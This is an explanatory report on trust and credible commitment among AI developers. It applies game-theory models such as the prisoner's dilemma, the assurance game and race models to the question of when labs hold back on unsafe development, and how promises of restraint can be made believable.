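# Trust and Credible Commitment Among AI Developers

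## What do trust and defection mean among AI developers?

Trust among AI developers is the confidence a company building advanced AI has that its rivals will not build or release a system that isn't safe enough. The subject combines AI governance with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose outcome depends on what others choose. Safety work takes time and money. A company that does this work when its rivals don't may fall behind, and a rival then releases the unsafe system anyway. So a company that would prefer to be careful may still rush because it expects the others to.

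In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) treated responsible AI development as a collective action problem, in which all the companies would do better if all cooperated, but each believes that not cooperating is in its own interest. All three worked at OpenAI at the time, so the description comes from inside the industry.

### The actors

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are the companies and laboratories that train the most capable general AI models. They are usually called "labs" for short.

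Individual researchers are actors too. They change employers and talk to former colleagues, so each lab learns a good deal second-hand about how the others behave. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025, *Against racing to AGI*) cited the continuing flow of talent between labs and countries as one sign that there was not yet a real race to AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every cognitive task).

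Governments can regulate the labs, back them or compete with one another through them. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), which draws on simulation games about the future of AI, reports races between companies alone, between companies with state backing, and directly between states. A promise between two labs may offer little assurance if a government can order one of them to break it.

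Much of the theory of AI races is about states, especially the United States and China, and applying it to companies requires care. A state may fear for its survival, while a company fears losing its market. Two companies in the same country are also subject to the same courts, which can enforce agreements between them, although the country's competition law can forbid some agreements.

### Restraint and defection in practice

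Restraint means choosing, for the sake of safety, not to train a system, release it or cut corners when doing so would bring an advantage. A lab that delays a product because it does not work is not showing restraint, since releasing it would bring no advantage. Askell and her co-authors say that careful development involves testing a system's safety and security while building it, evaluating its likely social impact before release, delaying release until the evidence is good enough, and abandoning projects that fall short.

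Labs can cooperate while still competing. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) states that developers cooperate by taking precautions. For example, two labs can compete for the same customers while both running the same tests.

Restraint hurts a company mainly because being first can be profitable. The first company to market may lock in users and secure scarce data, hardware and talent before its competitors. Askell and colleagues concede that this advantage does not always exist, since a latecomer can benefit from the leader's spending and learn from its mistakes. Where latecomers do well, companies are under less pressure to rush.

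Defection means breaking a shared restraint, openly or in secret, while others keep it. In game theory, the word also covers a lab that breaks the restraint when its rivals do too. A developer can defect by skipping a test. OpenAI imagined a company whose engineers have built an impressive image-recognition model but have not yet evaluated it properly in the real world. The company fears that a competitor will get there first, so it gambles on its limited in-house testing and releases the model. Outsiders can't tell from the release that a test was skipped.

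Another form of defection is releasing a product too early, with a known fault. In one example, a company sells control software for drones that meets the regulator's limit on failures, but the feature that explains the software's decisions is misleading. The company knows this and releases the software anyway. No rule stops it, because the regulators lack the expertise to notice.

The hardest breach to detect might be a training run that a lab secretly starts during an agreed pause. The lab would still own its data centres and run them for customers, so little need change on the outside. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper about a race between states to build superintelligence, is more optimistic about detection. It argues that building superintelligence would require enormous new data centres, which other states could easily observe. That argument applies better to new construction than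 to chips a company already has.

Real cases will often be less clear than these. Askell and her co-authors admit that their model sorts conduct too neatly into cooperating and defecting. Labs can invest more or less in safety. A lab may also defect without meaning to, because it failed to foresee what too little safety work would lead to. And if an agreement is vague, rivals may disagree about whether anyone broke it, and that disagreement can be as damaging as a breach.

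### Three kinds of trust

Askell and her co-authors define trust between AI companies as the probability, *p*, that one company assigns to another's cooperation, which here means keeping a shared restraint. They note that other definitions exist. *Theoretical Foundations of Trust* quotes a similar, older definition from Gambetta, who describes trust as the subjective probability that another party will perform some action, formed before one can monitor whether they do. A developer therefore relies on trust for what it cannot check, and verification (ways for outsiders or rivals to check that a promise is being kept) reduces that reliance.

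Robbins (2016) adds that trust is always in a particular party about a particular matter. A lab might be nearly certain that a rival tests whether its models can help with weapons, but strongly doubt that it would keep to a six-month pause.

Furlong, writing on how economists use the word "trust", points out that treating trust as a probability assumes people can attach a probability to any future event, and that some calculations may be too hard for them even when the information is available. That worry applies to AI. There is no record of how frontier labs behave under a long joint pause, so a lab's figure for *p* would be closer to a hunch than a forecast.

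A researcher may completely trust an old colleague at another lab and still doubt the lab, because the colleague does not decide when it releases a model. Such friendships are still a source of information about a rival, because someone who has worked under its management knows things about it that no public statement will reveal.

Public trust in AI is a different subject. It concerns whether people outside the industry are willing to rely on AI systems and the companies that sell them. A lab can be popular with the public while its competitors expect it to cut corners. OpenAI noted one connection between public trust and trust among labs. A bad failure at one company can damage public trust in the whole industry, so every lab has a stake in how careful the others are.

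### Two games

For labs, cooperating means holding back. Game theorists describe choices like these with four payoffs, each with a standard letter. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), T is the "temptation" payoff for defecting while the other side cooperates, R the "reward" when both cooperate, P the "punishment" when both defect, and S the "sucker" payoff for cooperating while the other side defects.

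In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both held back. The game goes back to work by Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher at the RAND Corporation around 1950. The table below uses the payoffs T=5, R=3, P=1 and S=0, as does New World Encyclopedia's *Prisoner's Dilemma*. Each cell gives Lab A's payoff and then Lab B's, and bold marks a lab's best reply to the other's choice.

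| Prisoner's dilemma | Lab B holds back | Lab B defects |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, **5** |
| Lab A defects | **5**, 0 | **1**, **1** |

If Lab B holds back, Lab A gets 3 by also holding back and 5 by defecting. If Lab B defects, Lab A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by defecting. Either way, Lab A should defect. Lab B faces the same payoffs, so both labs defect and get 1 each, when they could each have had 3 by holding back. Trust does not help in a single round of this game, because if Lab A were certain that Lab B would hold back, it would have even more to gain by defecting.

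In the assurance game, each player's best reply is to do what the other does, whether that is restraint or defection. It is also called the stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if everyone stays at his post, though any of them can leave to chase a hare alone. Here the payoffs are 4 for mutual restraint (R), 3 for defecting while the other shows restraint (T), 2 for mutual defection (P) and 0 for showing restraint while the other defects (S).

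| Assurance game | Lab B holds back | Lab B defects |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A holds back | **4**, **4** | 0, 3 |
| Lab A defects | 3, 0 | **2**, **2** |

If Lab B holds back, Lab A now gets 4 by holding back and only 3 by defecting. If Lab B defects, Lab A gets 0 by holding back and 2 by defecting. So there are two equilibria, or outcomes in which neither lab gains by changing course alone. Both labs prefer the one in which they both hold back, but they can still end up in the one in which they both defect.

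Distrust alone can lead a lab to defect, even if the outcome it most wants is for both labs to hold back. If Lab A has no idea what Lab B will do and gives even odds to each choice, holding back is worth 2 on average (half of 4 and half of 0) and defecting is worth 2.5 (half of 3 and half of 2). Lab A therefore defects, and Lab B may reason the same way. Skyrms (2001) uses similar numbers in *The Stag Hunt* to show that rational players can reach the better outcome but need "a measure of trust" to do so. How much trust they need depends on the payoffs.

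Moving first also has different effects in the two games. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that in an assurance game, the second player does best to copy the first, so the first can safely cooperate. A lab that visibly holds back could therefore start a general pause. In a prisoner's dilemma, the rival does best to defect and get a payoff of 5.

Cooperation is harder with more labs. If restraint works only when every lab joins, and a lab believes each of its four rivals has an independent 90 per cent chance of holding back, its estimate of the chance that all four will is only about 66 per cent.

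### Which game are the labs in?

Nobody has measured the payoffs, and which game best describes the race depends heavily on how dangerous one thinks racing is. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, whose main concern is states, first give the payoffs as advocates of racing see them. These are T=4, R=3, P=2 and S=0, which make a prisoner's dilemma. Once they count the catastrophic risks of racing and the benefits of cooperation, the payoffs become R=5, T=3, P=1 and S=0, an assurance game. They warn that only the ranking of these numbers matters, and the ranking rests on their own judgement of the risks. *The Manhattan Trap* similarly argues that if winning the race could still bring war, loss of control over the AI or the collapse of democracy at home, each side would rather not race as long as the other does not.

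*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which the two players do not even share an interest in restraint within a round. Each gets 2 if both act unsafely and 1 if both act safely. Game theorists call this kind of game Deadlock. Over the whole race, before accounting for the risk of disaster, two players who are always unsafe can expect 68 each, against 59 for two who are always safe. Mutual safety yields more only once the accumulated risk from unsafe play passes about 13 per cent, and even then each player is still tempted to act unsafely in every round.

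The risk in that experiment falls on the player who runs it, and who bears the risk seems to be the crux. A lab's leaders have good reason to rank mutual restraint first if they expect a catastrophe to ruin them along with everyone else. They have much less reason if they expect the harm to fall mostly on strangers, or do not believe in it. Askell and her co-authors point out that companies tend to underinvest in preventing harm to people who are not their customers.

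Labs may also have different payoffs from one another. Suppose Lab A has the payoffs of the assurance game and Lab B has those of the prisoner's dilemma. Lab B will defect whatever Lab A does, and Lab A, knowing this, does best to defect as well. One lab that does not take the danger seriously can therefore be enough to end restraint among labs that do. A mistaken belief that such a lab exists can have the same effect.

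### Credible commitment

A credible commitment is a promise that others have reason to believe, because whoever made it would be penalized for breaking it, would be seen breaking it, or could not break it. In the prisoner's dilemma table, a penalty of 3 for defecting lowers the payoff for defecting from 5 to 2 if the rival holds back and from 1 to −2 if the rival defects. Holding back gives 3 and 0 in those two cases, so it is now the better choice in both. *The Manhattan Trap* describes commitment devices in these terms, gives a public statement as an example of a weak one, and warns that a device's strength has to match the stakes.

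Verification makes a breach visible without changing the payoffs. In an assurance game, that may be enough to sustain restraint, since a lab that can see the others holding back wants to do the same.

A conditional commitment is a promise to hold back only if named others verifiably do the same. If Lab B believes such a promise from Lab A, it can choose only between mutual restraint and mutual defection, and in both games it prefers restraint (3 against 1, or 4 against 2). The games differ in why Lab B should believe the promise. In the assurance game, Lab A will want to keep its promise, but in a one-off prisoner's dilemma it will want to break it, so it needs another reason to keep it, either a penalty or the prospect of future dealings.

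### Trust as a resource

Trust is something like a resource for labs, because it makes later agreements easier to make. An inspection thorough enough to prove that a lab is keeping a pause may also expose its code and training methods, but labs that already trust one another can accept a less thorough one. Askell and colleagues suggest increasing openness in small steps, so that no single step offers much temptation to cheat.

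Trust is an unusual resource, though, because it consists of other people's beliefs about a lab. The lab can provide evidence, but then has to wait for others to be persuaded. Trust can be lost faster than it is gained, because when one company visibly loses confidence in another, the other has reason to respond in kind. Trust is also worth having only where it is warranted, since a lab that wrongly trusts a rival ends up with S, the worst payoff in either table.

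Skyrms gives a formal reason to expect mutual restraint to be more fragile than mutual defection. He studied large groups that play the stag hunt in random pairs, with strategies that earn higher payoffs spreading through the group. When nearly everyone defects, defecting earns the most, so the group returns to it after any small disturbance. Larger random changes can move the group either way, but with his payoffs it spends almost all its time defecting. Cooperation does better when players can quickly learn whom to deal with, because cooperators then find one another and prosper. Labs have only part of that freedom, since they can choose whom to share safety research with but not whom they race against.

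## Why would trust between developers make AI safer?

Trust between developers would make AI safer if labs are willing to hold back but don't because each expects the others to press on. A lab that expected restraint from its rivals would then stop cutting corners voluntarily. The amount of trust needed depends on the payoffs, and for some payoffs no amount is enough.

Other industries sell fairly safe products without competitors having to trust one another, so the argument needs to explain why AI might be different.

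### Why markets, liability and regulation may fall short

Drug companies also profit from reaching the market first, yet they don't generally compete by cutting back on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that established industries bear more of the cost of their failures. Customers stop buying a dangerous product, courts award damages to the people it hurts, and regulators can keep it off the market. AI companies face all three pressures, but probably less strongly.

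Customers can punish an unsafe product only if they can recognise one. Few people can judge the software in an aircraft, and a large neural network is no easier to judge, since even experts struggle to explain its decisions. Waiting to see which products fail is a bad way to find out, because a failure might be catastrophic. The company may also wrongly believe that its system is safe and skip precautions in good faith.

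Liability works only if someone can sue and can trace the harm to a particular company. Future generations can't sue, and no single company is responsible for a harm such as the gradual loss of trust in online information. The worst harms may also exceed what any company or insurer could pay. A company worth $100 billion loses the same $100 billion whether it causes $200 billion of damage or $2 trillion, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no extra reason to avoid the larger disaster.

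Regulators need to understand the technology in detail to write good rules, and companies can move to countries with looser ones. When Askell and her co-authors wrote in 2019, hardly any law was aimed specifically at AI. There is more now, including the European Union's AI Act of 2024, so this part of their case is weaker. But it is still hard to measure how dangerous a system is, and a rule is hard to enforce without such a measure.

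All three pressures could fail if AI progress were sudden. A company that got years ahead of the rest could secure a huge advantage before customers reacted or a court heard a case. Researchers disagree about whether AI will advance that suddenly.

None of this shows that trust can replace outside pressure. Askell and colleagues compare two schemes in which an industry polices itself. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an American industry body, inspects nuclear plants and spreads good practice. It has a better reputation than Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, possibly because it has an agreement with the government regulator, which can punish companies that fall short. Competitors may find it easier to cooperate when an outside body can penalise them.

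### The five factors

Suppose a lab assigns probability *p* to its rival holding back. Using the payoffs introduced earlier (R for mutual restraint, T for defecting while the rival holds back, P for mutual defection, S for holding back alone), the lab does better to hold back when

*p*R + (1 − *p*)S > *p*T + (1 − *p*)P

Askell and colleagues use this condition to derive five factors that favour cooperation. One is trust, and the other four are changes to the payoffs.

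| Factor | Change | What might bring it about |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | *p* rises | A lab explains its release decisions and lets outsiders examine its systems |
| Shared upside | R rises | Customers pay more for systems they know to be safe |
| Low exposure | S rises | Labs share solutions to safety problems, so a careful lab loses less time |
| Low advantage | T falls | Regulators fine a lab that releases an unsafe system |
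| Shared downside | P falls | Labs learn that a race would be worse for them than they had thought |

The last factor can lower P without anyone making the race more dangerous, because the payoffs are a lab's own estimates. Good evidence that the race is already dangerous can change those estimates.

### How much trust is enough?

Rearranging the condition gives *p*(R − T) > (1 − *p*)(P − S). Here R − T is what a lab gains by holding back when its rival does, and P − S is what it loses by holding back when its rival defects. In an assurance game both differences are positive, and restraint pays once *p* is above the threshold

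*p*\* = (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S))

With the assurance-game payoffs used earlier (R=4, T=3, P=2, S=0), the threshold is 2/(1+2), or 2/3. A lab should therefore defect if it thinks its rival is 60 per cent likely to hold back, but should hold back itself if it thinks the likelihood is 70 per cent. Raising S from 0 to 1 lowers the threshold to 1/(1+1), or 1/2. With these numbers, raising R to 5, lowering T to 2 or lowering P to 1 instead would also lower it to 1/2.

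More rivals make the threshold harder to reach. The lab described earlier was 90 per cent sure that each of its four rivals would hold back, and it put the chance that all four would at about 65.6 per cent. That is just under the threshold of 2/3, so the lab should defect if restraint works only when everyone joins.

The exact figure is only illustrative because it depends on the sizes of the payoffs. The assurance-game payoffs that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum propose (R=5, T=3, P=1, S=0), for example, give a threshold of only 1/3. The order of the payoffs determines which game the labs are playing, but not how much trust they need.

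In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, trust cannot make holding back the better choice for a lab. Suppose a lab gets T=5 if it defects while the other holds back, R=3 if both hold back, P=1 if both defect, and S=0 if it alone holds back. If *p* is the probability it assigns to the other lab holding back, its expected gain from holding back rather than defecting is *p*(3 − 5) + (1 − *p*)(0 − 1) = −1 − *p*. This is negative for every *p* and falls as *p* rises. Trust can help only once the payoffs change. If fines cut T from 5 to 2, for example, the labs would be in an assurance game, where holding back is the better choice when *p* is above 1/2.

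Trust and payoffs also affect each other. If Lab A learns that Lab B now has less to gain by cheating, it has reason to trust Lab B more. A fine for releasing unsafe systems can therefore help in two ways, by lowering the level of trust needed for cooperation and by raising each lab's trust in the others.

### A race in which teams choose how safe to be

Labs in these games either hold back or defect, but a real lab can give up a little safety or a lot. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a model of that choice, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI:

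1. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ.
2. Each team chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
3. Each team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first.
4. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

For example, a team with capability 0.9 and safety 0.8 scores 0.1. A less capable rival with capability 0.6 and safety 0.4 scores 0.2, so it wins, and the chance of disaster is then 60 per cent.

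The larger μ is, the more skill matters compared with cutting corners on safety. When μ is large, teams differ widely in capability, and a team gains little by skimping on safety. When μ is close to 0, teams are almost equally capable, and the most reckless one wins.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is "enmity". At an enmity of 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which reuses the model, explains enmity as how bad another firm's victory is compared with a disaster. At an enmity of 0.4, for example, losing to a successful rival is 40 per cent as bad as a disaster.

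Armstrong and colleagues then look for the equilibrium, where no team would gain if it alone changed its safety level. They do this under three assumptions about what the teams know.

In the first case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. The paper describes this as close to the real position in 2013, when researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by about ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it. But it also adds an expected loss of ε/*n* from disasters in cases where it would have won anyway. The expected gain and loss balance when *s* = μ/(*en*). If that number is above 1, the team chooses total safety.

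In the second, each team knows only its own capability. A team with capability *x* chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again capped at 1. Weak teams therefore take the biggest risks, because they can't win otherwise.

In the third case, every team knows every team's capability, and only the gap Δ between the best and second-best teams matters. The second team can win only by being less safe than the leader by more than Δ, and at some point the extra danger isn't worth it. The leader can therefore stay ahead with a safety level of Δ/*e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams, up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 1, a leader ahead by 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70 per cent risk of disaster. With an enmity of 0.5, the same lead allows a safety level of 0.6.

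The table shows the total risk of disaster for a few cases, worked out from the paper's formulas.

| Case | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e*=1, μ=2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 teams, *e*=0.5, μ=2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, *e*=0.5, μ=0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 5 teams, *e*=1, μ=2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Lower enmity between teams reduces the risk. So does a larger μ, which means that capability matters more, relative to skimping on safety, in deciding who wins. Adding teams usually raises the risk. The exception is when μ is large and each team knows only its own capability. A team desperate enough to skimp on safety then wins only if every other team is also weak, which is less likely with more teams.

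Surprisingly, the race in the model is always safest when teams know nothing about capabilities. A leader that knows a rival is close behind has to cut safety to stay ahead, while a team that knows nothing can't tell that the race is close. But making all capabilities public can be safer than keeping them private when both enmity and μ are low, as the third row of the table shows.

### What the race model implies about trust

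In this model's equilibrium, each team correctly predicts what the others will do and cuts corners because it benefits from doing so, so no distrust is misplaced. Expecting more restraint from rivals would therefore not help by itself. Lower enmity would help, but it is closer to goodwill than to trust in the sense used here, because enmity concerns how bad it would be if the rival won, not whether the rival will hold back.

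Enmity and trust are connected in practice. Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity by building trust between groups, sharing discoveries, merging projects or agreeing on common aims. They add that teams on better terms might also agree to leave the equilibrium together, which would involve trust in the narrower sense.

The result about knowledge seems to conflict only partly with Askell and colleagues, who want labs to be more open so that others can trust them. The dangerous knowledge in the race model is about how capable each team is, while Askell and colleagues mostly want labs to reveal how they make decisions and what precautions they take. A lab could in principle publish its safety tests without revealing how close it is to its next breakthrough. The two are harder to separate in tests for dangerous abilities, because the results give others information about both a system's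 safety and its capabilities.

The rest of the conflict comes from timing. Teams in the race model choose a safety level once and can't respond to what they see later. If labs can respond, knowing about a rival's progress has a benefit the model leaves out, because a lab can hold back for as long as it sees others doing the same.

### RAND's model

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) analyzes when a race is a prisoner's dilemma and when it is a coordination game, which this report calls an assurance game. The three authors, all at RAND, treat two countries as the players and assume that each country directs its own companies.

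Each country chooses once, without seeing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that puts less effort into reducing risk. Exactly one country will develop AGI, and it receives A while the other receives B. If both make the same choice, each has a 50 per cent chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance drops below 50 per cent, to *x*. If either country accelerates, both lose *c* because of the added risk of catastrophe.

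Accelerating against a slower rival therefore raises a country's expected payoff by (0.5 − *x*)(A − B), before counting the catastrophe. If this "racing gain" is larger than *c*, the game is a prisoner's dilemma and both countries accelerate. If it is smaller, mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are both equilibria, and both countries prefer mutual restraint.

RAND's payoffs also give a simple answer to how much trust is needed. The loss from holding back alone, P − S, equals the racing gain, and R − T equals *c* minus the racing gain. Putting these into the threshold formula gives

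*p*\* = racing gain / *c*

Suppose that A is 10, B is 2 and *x* is 25 per cent, so the racing gain is 0.25 × 8 = 2. If the shared cost is 8, a country should hold back if it thinks its rival is at least 25 per cent likely to do the same. If the cost is 3, that threshold rises to 67 per cent. If the cost is 1, the formula gives 200 per cent, so no amount of trust would justify holding back.

This matches the race model's account of what makes a race dangerous. A wide gap between A and B has the same effect as high enmity, and a low *x* the same effect as a small μ, because in both cases cutting corners gains a lot of ground. If latecomers did as well as leaders, A would equal B, the racing gain would be zero and countries would hardly need to trust each other. Abraham and colleagues list a possible advantage for latecomers among the things that could overturn their results.

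They also consider a race that unfolds over many rounds, where countries can punish cheating. Repeated rounds can make cooperation worthwhile even in a prisoner's dilemma. With the payoffs used earlier, a lab that cheats gains 2 in that round (5 instead of 3) but loses 2 in every later round (1 instead of 3) if its rival never cooperates again. That threat is enough to deter cheating if the lab expects at least one more round on average.

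However, the arrival of AGI ends the game. In RAND's version, AGI may arrive in any round, and until it does, both countries earn smaller returns from ordinary progress. If AGI is unlikely to arrive soon, and mutual restraint brings better returns in the meantime than mutual acceleration, the threat of retaliation can sustain restraint. In a prisoner's dilemma, then, the threat is weakest when labs believe AGI is close, because there may be no later round in which to punish anyone who accelerates.

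The model has only two players, who have identical payoffs and agree about the risks, whereas labs disagree about the risks a great deal. The cost *c* is also the same whether one country accelerates or both do, so in the model a country that holds back alone makes nobody safer. The RAND paper acknowledges that a race between two accelerating countries might be more dangerous than the model assumes.

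### Two models from 2026

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also models two states, but allows one to be ahead. Each state either races, with a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses to maximise safety. A pausing state can still win, but is less likely to. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors have posts at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

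In the model, there are four possible situations, depending mainly on how bad each state thinks a catastrophe would be compared with the value of winning safely. When states think it would be mild, both race. When they think it would be terrible, both pause whatever the other does. Between these is a situation called "Trust", in which each state pauses only if it expects the other to. For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race, with little uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, this middle range runs from a catastrophe about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good to one about 8.9 times as bad.

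The fourth situation, "Subversion", arises when one state is well ahead. The leader pauses because it will probably win anyway, and the laggard races because racing is its only chance. If the leader would win 88 per cent of the time when both make the same choice, Subversion arises when the catastrophe is between about 1.4 and 3.6 times as bad as winning is good. Trust doesn't help here, because the laggard would race even if it were sure that the leader would pause.

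Some experimental evidence supports worrying about laggards. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, human players turned to unsafe development when they fell behind.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) comes closest to the labs' situation because it models two firms that care only about profit. Each firm can speed up, slow down or stop at any moment, while safety research advances at a steady rate. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, there is a risk of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. "Pacing" means staying level with safety research.

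At low risk, two firms that start level can't keep up permanent pacing, because either would do better by racing. At high risk, it is no longer an equilibrium for both firms always to race. At intermediate risk, either outcome can last, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. In one example from this middle range, a firm with a small lead slows down while its rival keeps racing. It earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit, against 0.3448 if it had raced from the start. The difference is only about 1.5 per cent, but it is enough that a firm will race if it expects its rival to keep racing.

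When safety research moves faster, pacing can last across a wider range of risks, partly because a firm gives up less growth by staying level with that research.

In the basic model, firms see each other's progress immediately. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a firm can hide a new AI model for a while before releasing it, so a firm that cheats builds up a lead before its rival notices. When the risk is intermediate and its ceiling is low enough, pacing can be sustained only if this delay is short enough. Secrecy about capabilities therefore makes restraint harder in this case. This is the opposite of the 2013 result because these firms can react to what they learn.

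### Which game describes the labs?

RAND's model and the two from 2026 each have a range of risk in which trust determines whether labs race. If the risk is below that range, labs race however much they trust each other, so building trust doesn't help unless someone first changes the payoffs. If the risk is well above it, labs in the 2026 models have their own reasons to slow down. The argument for building trust is therefore strongest if the risk labs actually face is within that range.

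Whether they are depends partly on who would bear the cost of a catastrophe. Fudenberg and Koh count only lost profits, and point out that restraint would be easier if firms also cared about harm to others. It also depends on how much time a lab saves by cutting corners and how much better it is to come first than second.

The labs may also be playing several games at once. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark that puts AI models into game-theory scenarios, classifies races for capability as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as stag hunts. RAND's ratio suggests why this might be right. A standard safety test takes little time, so a lab gains little by skipping it, and modest trust may be enough. But a lab that stops a major training run could lose its lead. A lab might sensibly trust its rivals enough to run the test but not to stop the training run, even if it thinks they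 are equally honest about both.

This makes the assurance game a plausible description of everyday safety work, but a more doubtful description of a long pause in training. The case for a pause depends more on the lab's leaders believing that a catastrophe is likely and would ruin them too.

### When trust is misplaced

A lab that wrongly trusts its rival holds back while the rival goes ahead. In the assurance game used above, the average gain from holding back rather than defecting is 3*p* − 2, where *p* is now the rival's true probability of holding back. If Lab A believes this is 90 per cent and it is really 50 per cent, Lab A holds back and does worse by 0.5 on average than if it had defected. The opposite mistake can be just as harmful. If the true figure is 90 per cent and Lab A believes it is 50 per cent, Lab A defects and gives up an average gain of 0.7. Trust therefore needs to be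 accurate, and a campaign that simply raised it could do harm.

These are losses to the lab, and the public may fare differently. Suppose, in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, that two labs have full knowledge of each other's capabilities, enmity is 1 and Lab A leads by 0.1. If both play to win, Lab A defends its lead by dropping its safety level to 0.1, and the risk of disaster is 90 per cent. If Lab A instead trusts Lab B and stays totally safe, Lab B can overtake it with a safety level just under 0.9. Lab A loses the race, but the risk of disaster is only about 10 per cent, because Lab B had to give up so little safety to win.

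That comforting result depends on the cheating lab compromising safety only as much as it must to win. A lab that doesn't believe in the danger has no reason to be so careful. In RAND's model, one lab cheating is as dangerous as two, so Lab A's restraint would protect nobody. It would also leave the less careful developer ahead, with more money and influence over whatever comes next.

Good intentions aren't enough to make trust safe, either. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that even developers trying to act responsibly are likely to disagree about what is safe, so the least cautious of them may decide the outcome. It also cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. So a lab could be right to trust its closest competitors and still lose the race to a developer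 it had never considered.

A lab can also mistake another lab's honest delay in reporting for cheating. If it retaliates, the other lab may retaliate in turn. Askell and colleagues therefore see value in some forgiveness, which stops a single error from starting a cycle of distrust. But forgiveness also gives a lab that really is cheating more time to continue.

One way to limit the damage is to reduce how much a lab loses when it holds back and its rival defects. In the assurance game, raising S from 0 to 1 halves that loss, from 2 to 1. Sharing safety research has some of this effect, because a careful lab then falls less far behind, but it doesn't show the lab whether its rival is keeping its word.

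## What makes a promise of restraint believable?

A lab's announcement that it will hold back is weak evidence, since a lab that planned to cheat would announce the same thing. Rivals have reason to believe the promise only if it would have been harder for a cheating lab to make, or if something will make it harder to break. Much of the theory about this comes from the Cold War, when no court could make a nuclear power keep its word.

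### Giving up options

Thomas Schelling, an American economist who worked on nuclear strategy, argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people can gain by giving up some of their options. An army that burns the bridge behind it can't retreat, so an enemy who sees the fire has to expect a fight. Promises work in a similar way. Schelling thought companies benefit from a law that lets people sue them, because few people would lend money to a borrower they couldn't sue.

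Schelling gives the example of a kidnapper who loses his nerve and wants to free his victim, but fears that the victim will go to the police. The victim gladly promises not to, but will have no reason to keep the promise once free. Schelling's solution is for the victim to make the promise believable by confessing to something shameful, which the kidnapper could reveal if the victim broke it.

A lab that wanted its rivals to believe in a six-month pause could lease its spare chips to other businesses for those six months, on contracts it couldn't cancel. It would then lack the hardware for a large training run even if it changed its mind. Rivals would need to see the contracts and know that the lab wasn't renting chips elsewhere.

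Labs have few options they can permanently give up. A lab can't forget how to train a model, for instance. An irrevocable promise would also be risky, because a lab might need a large training run to fix a dangerous fault, or might discover that a rival has been cheating for months. Labs therefore have good reason to write exceptions into their promises, though rivals can reasonably worry about how a lab will use them.

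### Costly signals

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), the political scientist James Fearon distinguished two ways governments convince one another that they are serious, which he called tying hands and sinking costs. Leaders tie their hands when they make a public threat or promise, because voters may punish them for backing down. Mobilising troops is a way of sinking costs, since the money is gone whatever happens next.

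A lab constrains itself when it lets outsiders publish what they find. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access to its internal systems. Anthropic said it could not veto their findings on its risks, incidents and practices, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. If Anthropic breaks one of its own safety rules, it may now have to explain itself in public.

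Spending on safety is one way for a lab to sink costs. Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, but that money isn't sunk until they spend it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), claimed that the company has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. That would also be a sunk cost, if rivals could confirm it.

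Only tying hands changes what a lab gains by cheating. In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, a penalty of 3 for defecting makes restraint the better choice. A lab that instead spends 3 in advance loses that 3 whether or not it defects, so defecting is still the better choice.

Spending can at most show what kind of lab is making the promise, and even that is difficult. Suppose the payoffs are in billions of dollars. A lab with the assurance-game payoffs gains 2 if its rival believes its promise, because it gets 4 from mutual restraint instead of 2 from mutual defection. A lab with the prisoner's dilemma payoffs gains 4, because it gets 5 from cheating a trusting rival instead of 1 from a race. The lab that plans to cheat would therefore pay more for the signal than the honest lab. Safety research partly avoids this problem because a careful lab wants the results anyway, which makes the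 spending less of a burden.

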